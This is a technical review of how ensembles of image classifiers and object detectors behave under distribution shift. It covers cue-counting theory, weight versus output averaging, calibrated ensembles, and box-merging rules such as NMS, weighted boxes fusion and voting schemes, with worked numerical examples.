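Averaging the two models gives the right answer even though each model is wrong on its own. The shape supports "dog" in both models, while each misleading cue supports its wrong class in only one, so averaging halves the cue's effect.

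### A worked case with ten cues

Lin and colleagues analyze this theoretically with three classes. Each cue adds one point to the class it indicates, and the model picks the class with the most points. On source data, every cue indicates the right class. Under shift, the invariant cues still do, but each spurious cue breaks with probability $p$ and then indicates one of the three classes at random. With $p = 0.9$, a spurious cue indicates the true class with probability $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$ and each wrong class with probability 0.3. A broken cue changes for a whole class at once (all dogs in the new place might stand on grass), so the accuracies below are averages over many possible shifts.

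Suppose a model uses two invariant cues and three spurious ones. The true class always gets at least two points, so the model is certain to be wrong only if all three spurious cues indicate the same wrong class. The probability of that is $2 \times 0.3^3 = 0.054$. If two of them indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the true class is in a tie at two points. This has probability $6 \times 0.3^3 = 0.162$, and a random choice gets half of the ties wrong. The model's error rate is therefore

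$$0.054 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.162) = 0.135.$$

A second model uses two other invariant cues and three other spurious ones. Averaging the two models' logits amounts to counting all ten cues. The true class has at least four points, so it loses outright only if at least five of the six spurious cues indicate the same wrong class and none indicates the true one. This happens with probability 0.010, and ties happen with probability 0.034. Counting half the ties as errors gives an error rate of about $0.010 + 0.017 = 0.027$.

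Averaging thus raises accuracy from 86.5% to 97.3%. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6% and 97.4%. (One formula in the paper, $1 - p^3/9$, would put the single model at 91.9%, but it matches neither the simulations nor the count above.)

With ties broken at random, both models are wrong 1.8% of the time. The average is right in slightly under half of those cases, which accounts for less than one point of the 10.8-point improvement. Most of the rest comes from cases where one model is right by a wide enough margin to outweigh the other's mistake.

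The general result has a simple form. Suppose two models each use $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious cues, with none in common. A single model's accuracy under shift is an increasing function of

$$t = (1-p)\sqrt{n_s} + \frac{n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

and the ensemble's accuracy is the same function of $\sqrt{2}\,t$. Doubling the number of cues doubles the expected lead of the true class but increases the random scatter only by a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

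The gain from averaging shrinks when the models share cues. In the worked case, the ensemble's accuracy is 94.6% if the two models share one invariant cue and one spurious cue, and 86.5%, the same as for one model, if they share all five cues. If one model's logits are more than five times as large as the other's, that model determines almost every prediction and accuracy falls to 93.5%. Averaging with a model that has learned no invariant cues can be worse than using the better model alone.

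The theory also assumes that cues fail independently, but real cues often fail together. For example, a dog on a farm may appear with grass, a fence and a barn, which all indicate "cow", so two models that rely on different parts of the scene still make the same mistake.

A single model using all ten cues would give exactly the same answers as the ensemble. The theory is therefore an argument for relying on many cues, and combining models is one way to do that.

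### Digits with colored patches

To test the mechanism, Lin and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits, each with 32 colored patches. During training, the color of every patch perfectly predicts the digit. During testing, each patch takes a random color with probability $p$. They trained small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then summed the networks' outputs. In a control version of the dataset, all 32 patches always match in color, so there is only one spurious cue to learn.

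| Accuracy under shift | One network | Two | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate cues, $p = 0.7$ | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| 32 separate cues, $p = 0.8$ | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% |
| 32 separate cues, $p = 0.9$ | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| One cue, $p = 0.7$ | 37.4% | 37.3% | 37.4% |
| One cue, $p = 0.9$ | 19.3% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

The ensembles helped only when there were different cues to learn. Blackening individual patches showed that different networks relied on different patches.

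These are seed ensembles, and they seem to have the effective robustness that Abe and colleagues could not find in seed ensembles trained on photographs. A single network already gets 100% at $p = 0.1$, so adding members could not raise source accuracy, but it raised accuracy under shift by as much as 16.6 points (at $p = 0.75$, with sixteen networks). The dataset's design probably explains the difference. It has 32 equally reliable cues and a network needs only a few, so the random initialization determines which ones it learns. In real photographs some cues are much easier to learn than others, so networks with different seeds may learn mostly the same ones and behave more like the networks in the one-cue control.

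### Averaged weights are not averaged outputs

Lin and colleagues also looked for real photographs that every individual model gets wrong and the combined model gets right. They found many, but they combined the models by averaging their weights rather than their predictions.

The method, WiSE-FT, starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", which is called zero-shot classification. WiSE-FT fine-tunes CLIP, or trains it further, on ImageNet and then averages each weight's values from before and after fine-tuning. The result is one network that takes no more computation to run than either of the two it averages.

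| | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Averaged weights (WiSE-FT) | 81.7% | 63.0% |

On all five shifted test sets, the averaged network was right on a substantial share of the pictures that both originals got wrong. Both originals were right and the averaged network wrong on only about 0.5% of pictures. On some test sets, the averaged network did worse than the better original on pictures that exactly one of them got right. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned network's overconfidence. Fine-tuning in ways that limit overconfidence raised mean accuracy on the shifted sets to 64.9%.

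These numbers do not measure the effect of averaging the outputs of separately trained models. The two networks in WiSE-FT are one network at two stages of training, so their weights still correspond. Lin and colleagues note that averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch often gives accuracy close to random guessing. A given neuron can serve different functions in two such networks, and averaging its weights then preserves neither function. Model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained network, also depend on that shared starting point.

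Averaging outputs and averaging weights give different results even where both work. In the theory, a cue that both models learned counts twice as much as a cue that only one learned when outputs are averaged, and four times as much when weights are averaged, because the doubling occurs in both layers of the model. The word "ensemble" covers both operations, so readers have to check which one a paper used. In *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022), for example, the "ensembled" CLIP models are networks with interpolated weights.

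### Different versions of the same picture

Ensemble members can learn different cues from the same photographs. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained each network on a different version of each picture. The versions include edge maps and grayscale, blurred and sharpened copies, all of which ordinary image-processing formulas can produce. Any given corruption should leave some versions largely intact. For instance, a change in brightness hardly affects an edge map.

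For classification, they compared eight such ResNet-50 networks with a seed ensemble of eight. All the networks were trained only on clean ImageNet images, and both ensembles averaged the probabilities without weights. Performance on corrupted images is measured by mean corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network, so AlexNet scores 100.

| | Error on clean pictures | Mean corruption error |
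|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Seed ensemble of eight | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Eight versions of the picture | 21.6% | 67.9 |

The seed ensemble accounts for 5.8 of the 8.4 points of improvement over a single network, and the different versions add the other 2.6. The two ensembles have almost the same error on clean pictures, so the one with different versions is not just a better classifier in general.

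The comparison doesn't include scores for individual members. If a network trained on blurred pictures handles noise very well by itself, much of the gain might come from that one member. Tests on a related task, estimating which way the surfaces in a room face, suggest that no single version is enough. The blurred copy was the most useful under noise, and the sharpened copy was the most useful under changes in contrast. On this kind of task, the advantage over seed ensembles also grew as Yeo and colleagues added members.

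Under the strongest adversarial attack on the same task, a seed ensemble had a higher error than a single network, 15.7 compared with 14.4, while the ensemble with different versions had 12.8. That ensemble also gave more weight to less uncertain members, so the different versions may not fully explain its lower error.

### CLIP models trained on separate collections

The more obvious approach is to collect different training pictures for each member. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models separately on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each, taken from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two broader web crawls. Every model used a ResNet-50 as its image network, so the models differed mainly in their data.

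On the re-collected ImageNetV2, models from all six collections fell on the same line. On other test sets their strengths differed. Models trained on Shutterstock pictures did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Because they are good at different things, these models look ideal for an ensemble.

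Nguyen and colleagues averaged the logits of two models with equal weights, one trained on YFCC, a collection from Flickr, and the other on LAION, a web crawl. On the plot of ImageNet accuracy against shifted accuracy used to measure effective robustness, the ensembles fell on the same line as single models trained on an equal mixture of the two collections. That line was between the lines for models trained on each collection alone, so the ensembles had less effective robustness than models trained on the better collection for that shift. The pattern was the same with all six CLIP models, and with ordinary classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

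Less effective robustness does not have to mean lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues use a probit scale, which stretches accuracies much as the logit does, and on it their theory for two classes gives straight lines through the point where both accuracies are 50%. In this invented example, the slopes are 0.5 for collection A, 0.8 for collection B and 0.65 for the mixture:

| | Source data | Shifted data |
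|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A | 70% | 60% |
| Model trained on B | 70% | 66% |
| Ensemble of the two | 76% | 68% |
| Better single model trained on B | 76% | 71% |

The ensemble is the most accurate choice when only the first two models are available, but training another model that makes better use of collection B would improve accuracy more.

The theory gives a reason for the intermediate line. It treats each classifier as a direction $\theta$ in the space of inputs. The slope of the line is

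$$\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}}, \theta)\,\rho_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{source}}, \theta)\,\rho_{\text{source}}},$$

where each cosine measures how well the classifier's direction matches the ideal one for that test set, and $\rho$ measures how clearly the classes in that set differ. Combining two linear classifiers produces another linear classifier whose direction is between theirs, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that its slope is then in between too. For such models, combining the outputs is equivalent to combining the training data. Real networks are not linear, but the experiments came out the same way.

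This helps explain why Abe and colleagues found no effective robustness in ensembles with mixed architectures. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on several hundred models, in which changing the architecture, training algorithm or training set size rarely moved a model off the line, but changing the pretraining data could. Different architectures trained on ImageNet therefore share a line and their average stays on it, while models trained on different datasets lie on different lines and their average falls between them. Averaging can raise accuracy in both cases, but it does not lift the ensemble above the line of its most robust member.

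Yeo and colleagues' result fits less well, because their ensemble did better on corrupted pictures than a seed ensemble with the same clean error, even though its members all learned from the same photographs. Perhaps some versions of the picture put a member on a higher line, as a different collection would. Corruptions are also a poor test of the idea, since Abe and colleagues found that even single networks do not follow a clear line under the most severe ones.

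### A standard model and a robust one

Methods that make a classifier more robust often lower its accuracy on source data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this trade-off by pairing a standard model with a robust one. The robust models varied by dataset and included a pretrained network with only its last layer retrained, zero-shot CLIP, and a model trained without unreliable inputs such as location coordinates.

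For each model, they chose a temperature that made its mean confidence on held-out source data equal to its accuracy there. They then averaged the two models' probabilities with equal weights. No shifted data went into either step. Across eleven natural shifts, the average results and some individual ones were:

| Accuracy on shifted data | Standard | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30: new subtypes of familiar categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
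| Living-17: new subtypes of familiar animals | 77.7% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Cropland: satellite images of other US states | 85.6% | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| CelebA: faces with hats after training without | 74.5% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Mean of all eleven shifts | 65.2% | 72.3% | 74.5% |

On source data the ensemble averaged 90.3%, compared with 88.7% for the standard models and 86.8% for the robust ones. It matched or beat the better of its two members on ten of the eleven shifts.

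The ImageNet pair shows how an ensemble protects a user who does not know which shift to expect. The robust model, zero-shot CLIP, led the standard model by 25 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, but trailed it by almost 10 points on ImageNetV2. The ensemble matched or beat the better model on both.

The gain over the model with the best source accuracy is somewhat smaller than the 9.3-point gain over the standard models. On three of the nine source datasets, the robust model was also more accurate on source data, so a user would have picked it anyway.

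Kumar and colleagues analyze ensembles that sum the two models' logits, assuming that the models' outputs are independent given the class. They prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model when the shift removes the standard model's cues or weakens both models' evidence in proportion, and that its accuracy is between theirs when the standard model's cues reverse. For example, suppose there are two classes and the robust model's logits favor the true one by 1. If the standard model's cues are missing, it contributes 0 and the sum is still 1. If both models' evidence weakens in proportion, the sum shrinks but still favors the same class. If the cues reverse and the standard model favors the wrong class by 2, the sum is −1 and the ensemble is wrong.

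In tests on three datasets with reversed cues, combining a robust model with a standard one lowered the average score by an estimated 8 points. The robust models alone averaged 83.2%, while the published averages imply about 75% for the ensembles. One of the datasets, Waterbirds, consists of images, and the other two consist of text. In Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear over water in the training data and over land in the shifted data. The standard model scored 60.4% and the robust one 88.1%, measured on the worst-performing group of images. Whether to pair a robust model with a standard one therefore depends partly on whether the spurious cues are likely to disappear or to reverse.

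Calibrating the members also helped. Over all fourteen datasets, the ensembles averaged 74.7% with calibration and 73.1% without it, while the robust models alone averaged 74.6%. Earlier work found that calibrating the members of seed ensembles did not help. Seed members tend to be overconfident to the same degree, but a standard and a robust model may not be. After temperature scaling, the calibration error under shift was still 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones, but the scaling apparently removed most of the mismatch in their overconfidence. Kumar and colleagues also found that averaging probabilities was slightly more reliable under shift than adding logits.

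### New data, one robust member, or combining

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, most of the ensemble's improvement over the standard model comes from the robust model alone. Replacing the standard model with the robust one raises mean accuracy on shifted data by 7.1 points, and combining the two adds another 2.2. If the ensemble were compared only with the standard model, all 9.3 points would appear to come from combining.

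The 2.2-point gain exceeds the general benefit of combining two models. Kumar and colleagues report that the mixed pair also beat calibrated pairs of two standard models and of two robust models. These pairs are the right control because they have the same number of members as the mixed pair. However, in several of the mixed pairs, both members started from the same pretrained network, so the result does not strictly apply to models trained independently from the beginning.

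As with the CLIP models, the ensemble's robustness was between that of its members. Mean accuracy was lower on the shifted data than on the source data by 23.5 points for the standard models, 14.5 for the robust ones and 15.8 for the ensembles. This is a crude measure, especially because ImageNet is the source dataset for three of the eleven shifts. But it suggests that the ensemble does best under shift because it keeps most of the robust model's robustness and is more accurate overall.

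The CLIP models differed in robustness because of their training data. Averaging their outputs had the same effect as mixing the data collections, and the result was less robust than the model trained on the best collection. The experiment with different versions of a picture added no new data, and an ensemble of models that differed only in random seed produced more than two thirds of the same gain. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore came from combining models, compared with a minority of the gain in the third experiment.

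None of the three experiments includes a larger single network with the same total computation. The closest thing to it is Kumar and colleagues' comparison with self-training, which uses a model's own predictions on unlabeled source pictures to train one final model. On three datasets the results were close:

| Accuracy on shifted data | Self-trained single model | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
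| Cropland | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Landcover, satellite measurements over time | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 77.6% |

The single model needs a lot of unlabeled data during training but only half the computation when it runs. As in the theory with ten cues, one model can apparently get the same benefit if it learns good cues during training.

### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Most teams now fine-tune a large pretrained vision model. An ensemble of these fine-tuned models can outperform all of its members and still do worse than the pretrained model they came from. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) describes a similar risk for single models. After fine-tuning on sketches, none of the robust fine-tuning methods it considers did better than the zero-shot model on photos, paintings and clip art. The "implicit ensembling" in the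 title again refers to averaging weights, so the result is not direct evidence about averaging outputs. Still, anyone testing an ensemble of fine-tuned models should include the original pretrained model in the comparison, and perhaps in the ensemble, as Kumar and colleagues did with CLIP.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests the calibration of pretrained models for satellite images when clouds cover part of the scene. Temperatures fitted on clear images did not help under moderately heavy cloud, where the mean calibration error rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. Deep ensembles only partly reduced the error.

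Kumar and colleagues' method relies on temperatures of this kind. The failure does not refute the method, which needs the two models to be similarly confident and can work even if both are somewhat overconfident. But if clouds made one model far more overconfident than the other, the average would mostly reflect that model's predictions, and the problem would not be detectable from source data.

The most encouraging recent result for mixed ensembles comes from the 2026 brain-tumor comparison, which combined convolutional networks, transformers and pretrained foundation models. On scans from a new collection, both voting and plain averaging matched the member that scored best on those scans. But this could also happen if one or two members handled the new scans well and the others did not lower the ensemble's performance. To test whether mixing models helped, someone would have to run the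 same number of copies of the best model, trained with different seeds, as an ensemble on the same scans.

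## How the boxes of several object detectors are merged

Classifiers can vote because each makes one prediction about the whole picture, but object detectors return lists of boxes. For the same street scene, one detector may return eleven boxes and another seven, in a different order and with slightly different edges. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues, 2026) explains that ensembles of detectors therefore pool all the boxes and then remove the duplicates, rather than averaging their members' outputs directly.

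Merging the boxes of several detectors requires deciding which boxes refer to the same object, and what it means when one detector reports a pedestrian and another reports nothing there. Neither question arises when combining classifiers.

### From a pool of boxes to one list

Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, give a procedure that works with any detectors, because it uses only their final boxes:

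1. Pool the boxes from all $m$ detectors in one list.
2. Group boxes that have the same class and overlap one another with an IoU above 0.5.
3. Keep or drop each group according to how many boxes it contains.
4. Reduce each remaining group to a single box.

Step 3 decides whether the ensemble reports an object, and step 4 sets the box's location and score. The procedure ignores which detector each box came from, so two overlapping boxes from one detector count as two votes. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (Campi, Tondo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing at most one box per detector in a group.

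If the IoU threshold in step 2 is too low, boxes around two neighbouring objects merge into one. *Detection and Classification of (Pre)Cancerous Cells in Pap Smears* (2026) combines three detectors and uses a threshold of 0.7 to keep apart neighbouring cell nuclei, which often overlap under the microscope. But a high threshold splits detections of the same object. If two detectors place boxes of the same size 5 pixels apart horizontally, the IoU is 0.90 for boxes 100 pixels wide but only 0.60 for boxes 20 pixels wide. At a threshold of 0.7, the ensemble would treat the small boxes as two objects, each detected by only one model. This error is therefore more likely for distant pedestrians than for nearby trucks, and more likely for any object whose outline is hard to locate in fog.

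### Six detectors, two of which see a pedestrian

For step 3, Casado-García and Heras define three rules. The affirmative rule keeps every group, even one with a single box. The consensus rule keeps a group only if it has more than $m/2$ boxes, and the unanimous rule only if it has $m$.

The definition of consensus varies. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, require only $m/2$ or more boxes. The two definitions agree when the number of detectors is odd. With two detectors, however, the original definition is the same as the unanimous rule, and theirs is the same as the affirmative rule.

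*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares other rules for six detectors. It matches boxes by position alone, so detectors can disagree about the class of the same object. Plurality voting counts only the active detectors, meaning those that report the object, and picks the class with the most votes. The most confident detector breaks ties. Quorum voting also requires at least $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor + 1$ of the $m$ detectors to be active, which is four out of six. Strict voting counts "no detection" as a vote, so the ensemble reports an object only if some class gets more votes than "no detection".

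Suppose a pedestrian is walking through snow and only two of the six detectors report anything there:

| Rule | Both say pedestrian | One says pedestrian, one says vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | a pedestrian | a pedestrian and a vehicle |
| Consensus | nothing | nothing |
| Unanimous | nothing | nothing |
| Plurality among active detectors | a pedestrian | the class with the higher confidence |
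| Quorum | nothing | nothing |
| Strict | nothing (4 votes to 2) | nothing (4 votes to 1 and 1) |

In the right-hand column, the affirmative rule is certain to produce a false positive, since the object can't be both. Consensus and quorum give different results when more detectors are active. If two detect a pedestrian, one detects a vehicle, one detects a building and two detect nothing, the four active detectors form a quorum and the quorum rule selects pedestrian, but no class has the four boxes that consensus requires.

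Keeping more groups raises recall and usually lowers precision, and requiring agreement does the opposite. Casado-García and Heras illustrate this by running a single leaf-pore detector on nine altered copies of each image. Their counts imply that the detector had 88% precision and 93% recall on the original images. The affirmative rule changed these to 83% and 95%, consensus to 91% and 93%, and unanimity to 95% and 69%.

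Plurality looks safer in Leiva and colleagues' setup than it would be in use. They matched boxes using the known positions of the real objects, which a deployed system does not have, and in their main tests they first removed every detection that matched no object. In deployment, plurality would keep every false detection made by only one detector, just as the affirmative rule does.

### Picking one box or averaging them

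Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the usual way to reduce overlapping boxes to one, and most detectors already apply it to their own output. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. A variant, soft-NMS, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. When NMS is applied to the pooled boxes of several detectors, it works like the affirmative rule. It keeps the highest-scoring box on each object and leaves its score unchanged, regardless of how many other detectors found the same object.

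If every detector places its box slightly wrong, NMS can only pick one of the wrong boxes. *Weighted Boxes Fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) introduced an algorithm of the same name (WBF) that uses all of them. WBF goes through the pooled boxes from the highest score to the lowest. It adds each box to an existing cluster if the box's IoU with that cluster's fused box exceeds a threshold, for which 0.55 worked well in the paper's experiments. Otherwise, the box starts a new cluster.

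After each addition, the algorithm recomputes the fused box from the $T$ boxes in the cluster. Each coordinate $X$ is an average weighted by the boxes' scores $C_i$, and the fused score $C$ is the plain mean:

$$X = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i X_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i .$$

At the end, with $N$ detectors, it multiplies each fused score by $T/N$. (A variant uses $\min(T,N)/N$, because a cluster can contain more boxes than there are detectors.)

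Suppose two of three detectors report a car, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and place its left edge at pixels 100 and 110. The fused edge is at

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 110}{0.9 + 0.6} = 104,$$

closer to the more confident detector's edge. The mean score is 0.75, and multiplying it by 2/3 gives 0.50. Only one detector reports a cyclist, with a score of 0.9. That box stays where it is, but its score falls to 0.30. NMS would have given both the car and the cyclist 0.9.

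The two steps for the score together give $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$, the mean over all detectors, counting a detector that finds no box as 0. A fused score therefore can't exceed $T/N$. If a user keeps only boxes that score above 0.5, the ensemble will miss every object found by half of the detectors or fewer, however confident they are. WBF itself doesn't delete boxes found by only one detector, but a confidence threshold carried over from a single detector can turn WBF into a majority rule. Mean average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so under that metric a lone box moves down the ranking but still counts.

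Because the fused box moves as boxes join it, WBF can also return two boxes for an object where NMS would return one. Suppose three detectors place boxes of equal size on a truck, each a quarter of a width to the right of the one before, with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 from left to right. Both outer boxes have an IoU of 0.6 with the middle one, so NMS with a threshold of 0.55 deletes them. WBF starts with the middle box and adds the left one, which moves the fused box to the left. The right box then has an IoU of only 0.46 with the fused box, so WBF puts it in a new cluster.

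WBF also needs fairly clean input. When Solovyev and colleagues applied each method to the 500 raw boxes of a single detector, WBF reached an mAP50 of 45.3% and NMS reached 49.0%, a gap they attribute to the many wrong boxes with low scores. Each detector should therefore apply its own NMS before WBF merges the results.

### What a silent detector means

Whether a merged box's score should drop when a detector doesn't find the object depends on why the detector didn't find it. Campi and colleagues use the same score as WBF to detect organoids, small lab-grown tissue structures. They trained each detector on the labels of one of two experts, one of whom marked about 60 organoids per image and the other about 40. If a detector doesn't find an object here, the expert whose labels it was trained on probably wouldn't have marked it either, so the lower score reflects a real disagreement between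 the experts.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, combine a detector for ordinary images with one for thermal images. The ordinary camera often can't see people at night, so they treat silence as missing information, not as a vote against the object. A lone box keeps its score. If both detectors report an object, Chen and colleagues combine the scores with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent once the true class $y$ is known:

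$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x_1)\,p(y \mid x_2)}{p(y)} .$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the class is. If a person and background are equally likely beforehand, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 for a person give $0.56/(0.56+0.06) = 0.90$. A plain average would give 0.75, which would rank a person detected by both cameras below one detected by a single camera with a score of 0.85.

The independence assumption is more plausible for detectors that use two different kinds of camera than for detectors that all see the same image. If detectors that share an image tend to make the same mistakes, multiplying their scores counts the same evidence more than once.

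In *DRAFE*, Agbobli, Agorku and colleagues (2026) also lower a box's score very little when other detectors don't report it. Their ensemble of three detectors is meant for traffic cameras in cities absent from the training data. They warn that aggressive suppression can remove uncertain but correct boxes in such cities. They match the boxes of two supporting detectors to those of the strongest one. Each group of matched boxes gets its highest score, plus 3% for every additional detector that agrees. A box that only a supporting detector reports keeps 97% of its score.

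For the car and the cyclist, the four methods give:

| Method | Car's left edge | Car's score | Cyclist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMS | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| WBF | 104 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bayes' rule | 104 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| DRAFE | 103.4 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The row for Bayes' rule uses score-weighted coordinates, one of the options Chen and colleagues tested. DRAFE also weights each detector by a fixed reliability. The DRAFE row shows the result if the strongest detector supplied the car's 0.9, the more reliable supporting detector supplied the 0.6, and a supporting detector found the cyclist.

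*BoardVision* (2025), which uses two detectors to find defects on circuit boards, fuses the boxes they agree on and applies separate rules to decide whether to keep a box that only one of them reports.

When one detector reports a box and another doesn't, how much this should lower confidence in the box depends on how often the second detector finds such objects. Suppose the box has an 85% chance of being right, or odds of 5.7 to 1, before the second detector's output is considered. Assume that the two err independently and that the second almost never reports a box where there is no object. If the second detector normally finds 90% of real objects, it misses 10%, so the lack of a second box cuts the odds to 0.57 to 1, or a 36% chance. If fog has reduced its recall to 30%, it misses 70%, and the odds fall only to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A heavy penalty for a missing box is therefore reasonable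 on source data but too harsh when a shift causes many misses, yet WBF applies the same factor $T/N$ in both cases.

### When detectors begin to miss objects

An invented example shows why the choice of merging rule matters more under shift. Six detectors each find a given object with 90% probability on source data and 40% on shifted data, independently of one another. Each also reports an average of 0.1 false alarms per image on source data and 0.5 on shifted data, and no two false alarms are in the same place.

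| | Objects found, source | False alarms per image, source | Objects found, shifted | False alarms per image, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 0.1 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Affirmative | almost 100% | 0.6 | 95% | 3.0 |
| Consensus | 98% | 0 | 18% | 0 |
| Unanimous | 53% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |

On source data, consensus finds nearly every object and removes all the false alarms. On shifted data, it finds fewer than half as many objects as a single detector does. As in Condorcet's calculation, requiring a majority helps when most detectors see the object and hurts when most of them miss it. The affirmative rule still finds 95% of the objects under shift, but it also keeps the false alarms of all six detectors, so with five objects per image its precision is 61%, compared with 80% for one detector.

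The problem is worse when the detectors are specialists. If only the detector trained on fog still works in fog, the consensus rule discards every box that only this detector finds. The affirmative rule keeps those boxes, but it also keeps the false alarms of the five detectors that were not trained on fog.

No rule can correct a mistake that all six detectors share. Nagao and Machida measure how much the choice of rule can matter by calculating how often at least one detector is right and how often all of them are. They recommend the affirmative or consensus rule if the gap between these rates is large, and the unanimous rule if the detectors are often all right. Casado-García and Heras instead base the choice on the type of error, recommending the affirmative rule for detectors that miss many objects but raise few false alarms, and the unanimous rule for the opposite case. Both approaches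 require labelled images, and a choice made on source images may be wrong once a shift has changed how often the detectors miss objects.

### Scores on different scales

NMS and WBF compare scores from different detectors, which makes sense only if a score of 0.9 means about the same for each. *MOCAE* (Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues, 2023) explains why it often doesn't. Some detectors multiply the class probability by an estimate of how well the box is centred on the object, while others take the geometric mean of the class probability and an estimated IoU. The loss function and the length of training also affect the scores.

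Oksuz and colleagues used NMS to combine three detectors that performed similarly on ordinary photographs. The most confident detector supplied 96.5% of the final boxes, although it had the lowest average recall (recall averaged over several IoU thresholds). NMS discarded most of the other two detectors' boxes, and the ensemble's average recall was 59.7%, lower than the 60.8% and 61.1% those two detectors achieved alone.

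To fix this, they calibrated each detector before pooling the boxes. Using 500 labelled images, they fitted a curve for each detector that converts its score into the expected IoU between the box and the object. NMS then tends to keep the box that fits best, whichever detector it came from. Average recall rose to 62.3%, and each detector supplied between 26% and 40% of the final boxes.

Calibration should use the scores that enter the merge, because a detector's own NMS can change how well they are calibrated. In *From Black-box to White-box* (2021), Faster R-CNN's scores were fairly well calibrated before NMS and overconfident after it. More simply, Pavlitska and colleagues multiplied each detector's scores by its relative mAP before merging, which improved every merging method they tested. This gives more weight to the better detector but doesn't put the scores on a common scale.

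Curves fitted on source images may fail under shift, as the temperatures for classifiers did. Suppose that in fog one detector still gives its boxes a score of 0.9 even though they no longer fit the objects well, while another's scores have fallen to 0.4 along with its accuracy. WBF then gives the overconfident detector more than twice the weight in every coordinate.

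## Object detectors tested in changed weather, sensors and scenes

The benchmark MDS-A (Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial) closely resembles the invented case of six detectors that begin to miss objects. The task is to detect pedestrians, vehicles, construction and nature in simulated aerial images of a city. MDS-A has six training sets, one each for rain, snow, fog, falling maple leaves, dust and clear weather. Its 15 test sets mix these weather effects at different intensities, so each is a distribution shift for a detector trained on a single condition.

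Two studies each trained six specialist detectors on these sets, one per condition, and reached opposite conclusions about voting. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, found that a majority vote scored below both the average detector and the best one on all 15 test sets. On the first set, the vote had an F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.52 for the average detector and 0.57 for the best. In an August 2026 follow-up, Leiva and colleagues trained six new detectors and found that plurality voting beat the best of them on all 15 sets.

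| Mean F1 over the 15 test sets | 2025 study | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average detector | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Best detector | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Majority vote, as defined in 2025 | 0.20 | |
| Plurality among detectors that report the object | | 0.64 |
| Quorum or strict voting | | 0.46 |
| Consistent selection, exact | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Consistent selection, greedy | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Neither paper explains how the researchers picked the best detector. If they picked it separately for each test set, it is the oracle best model, and plurality's 9-point lead is more impressive than the same lead over a detector chosen in advance.

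### Why the two votes came out differently

The voting rule probably explains most of the disagreement. The follow-up isolates its effect because it applied every rule to the boxes from the same six detectors. Switching from plurality, which ignores detectors that output no box, to quorum or strict voting lowered the mean F1 from 0.64 to 0.46. Quorum and strict voting scored below the average detector on all 15 sets, like the majority vote of 2025.

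The 2025 paper defines its vote only as choosing the most common class across the models, so it is unclear whether a detector that reported no object counted as a vote against one. It probably did, or the procedure had a similar effect, because the vote's F1 was far below the average detector's. That would be hard to explain if only the detectors that reported an object had voted, since the vote would then have kept every object that even one detector found.

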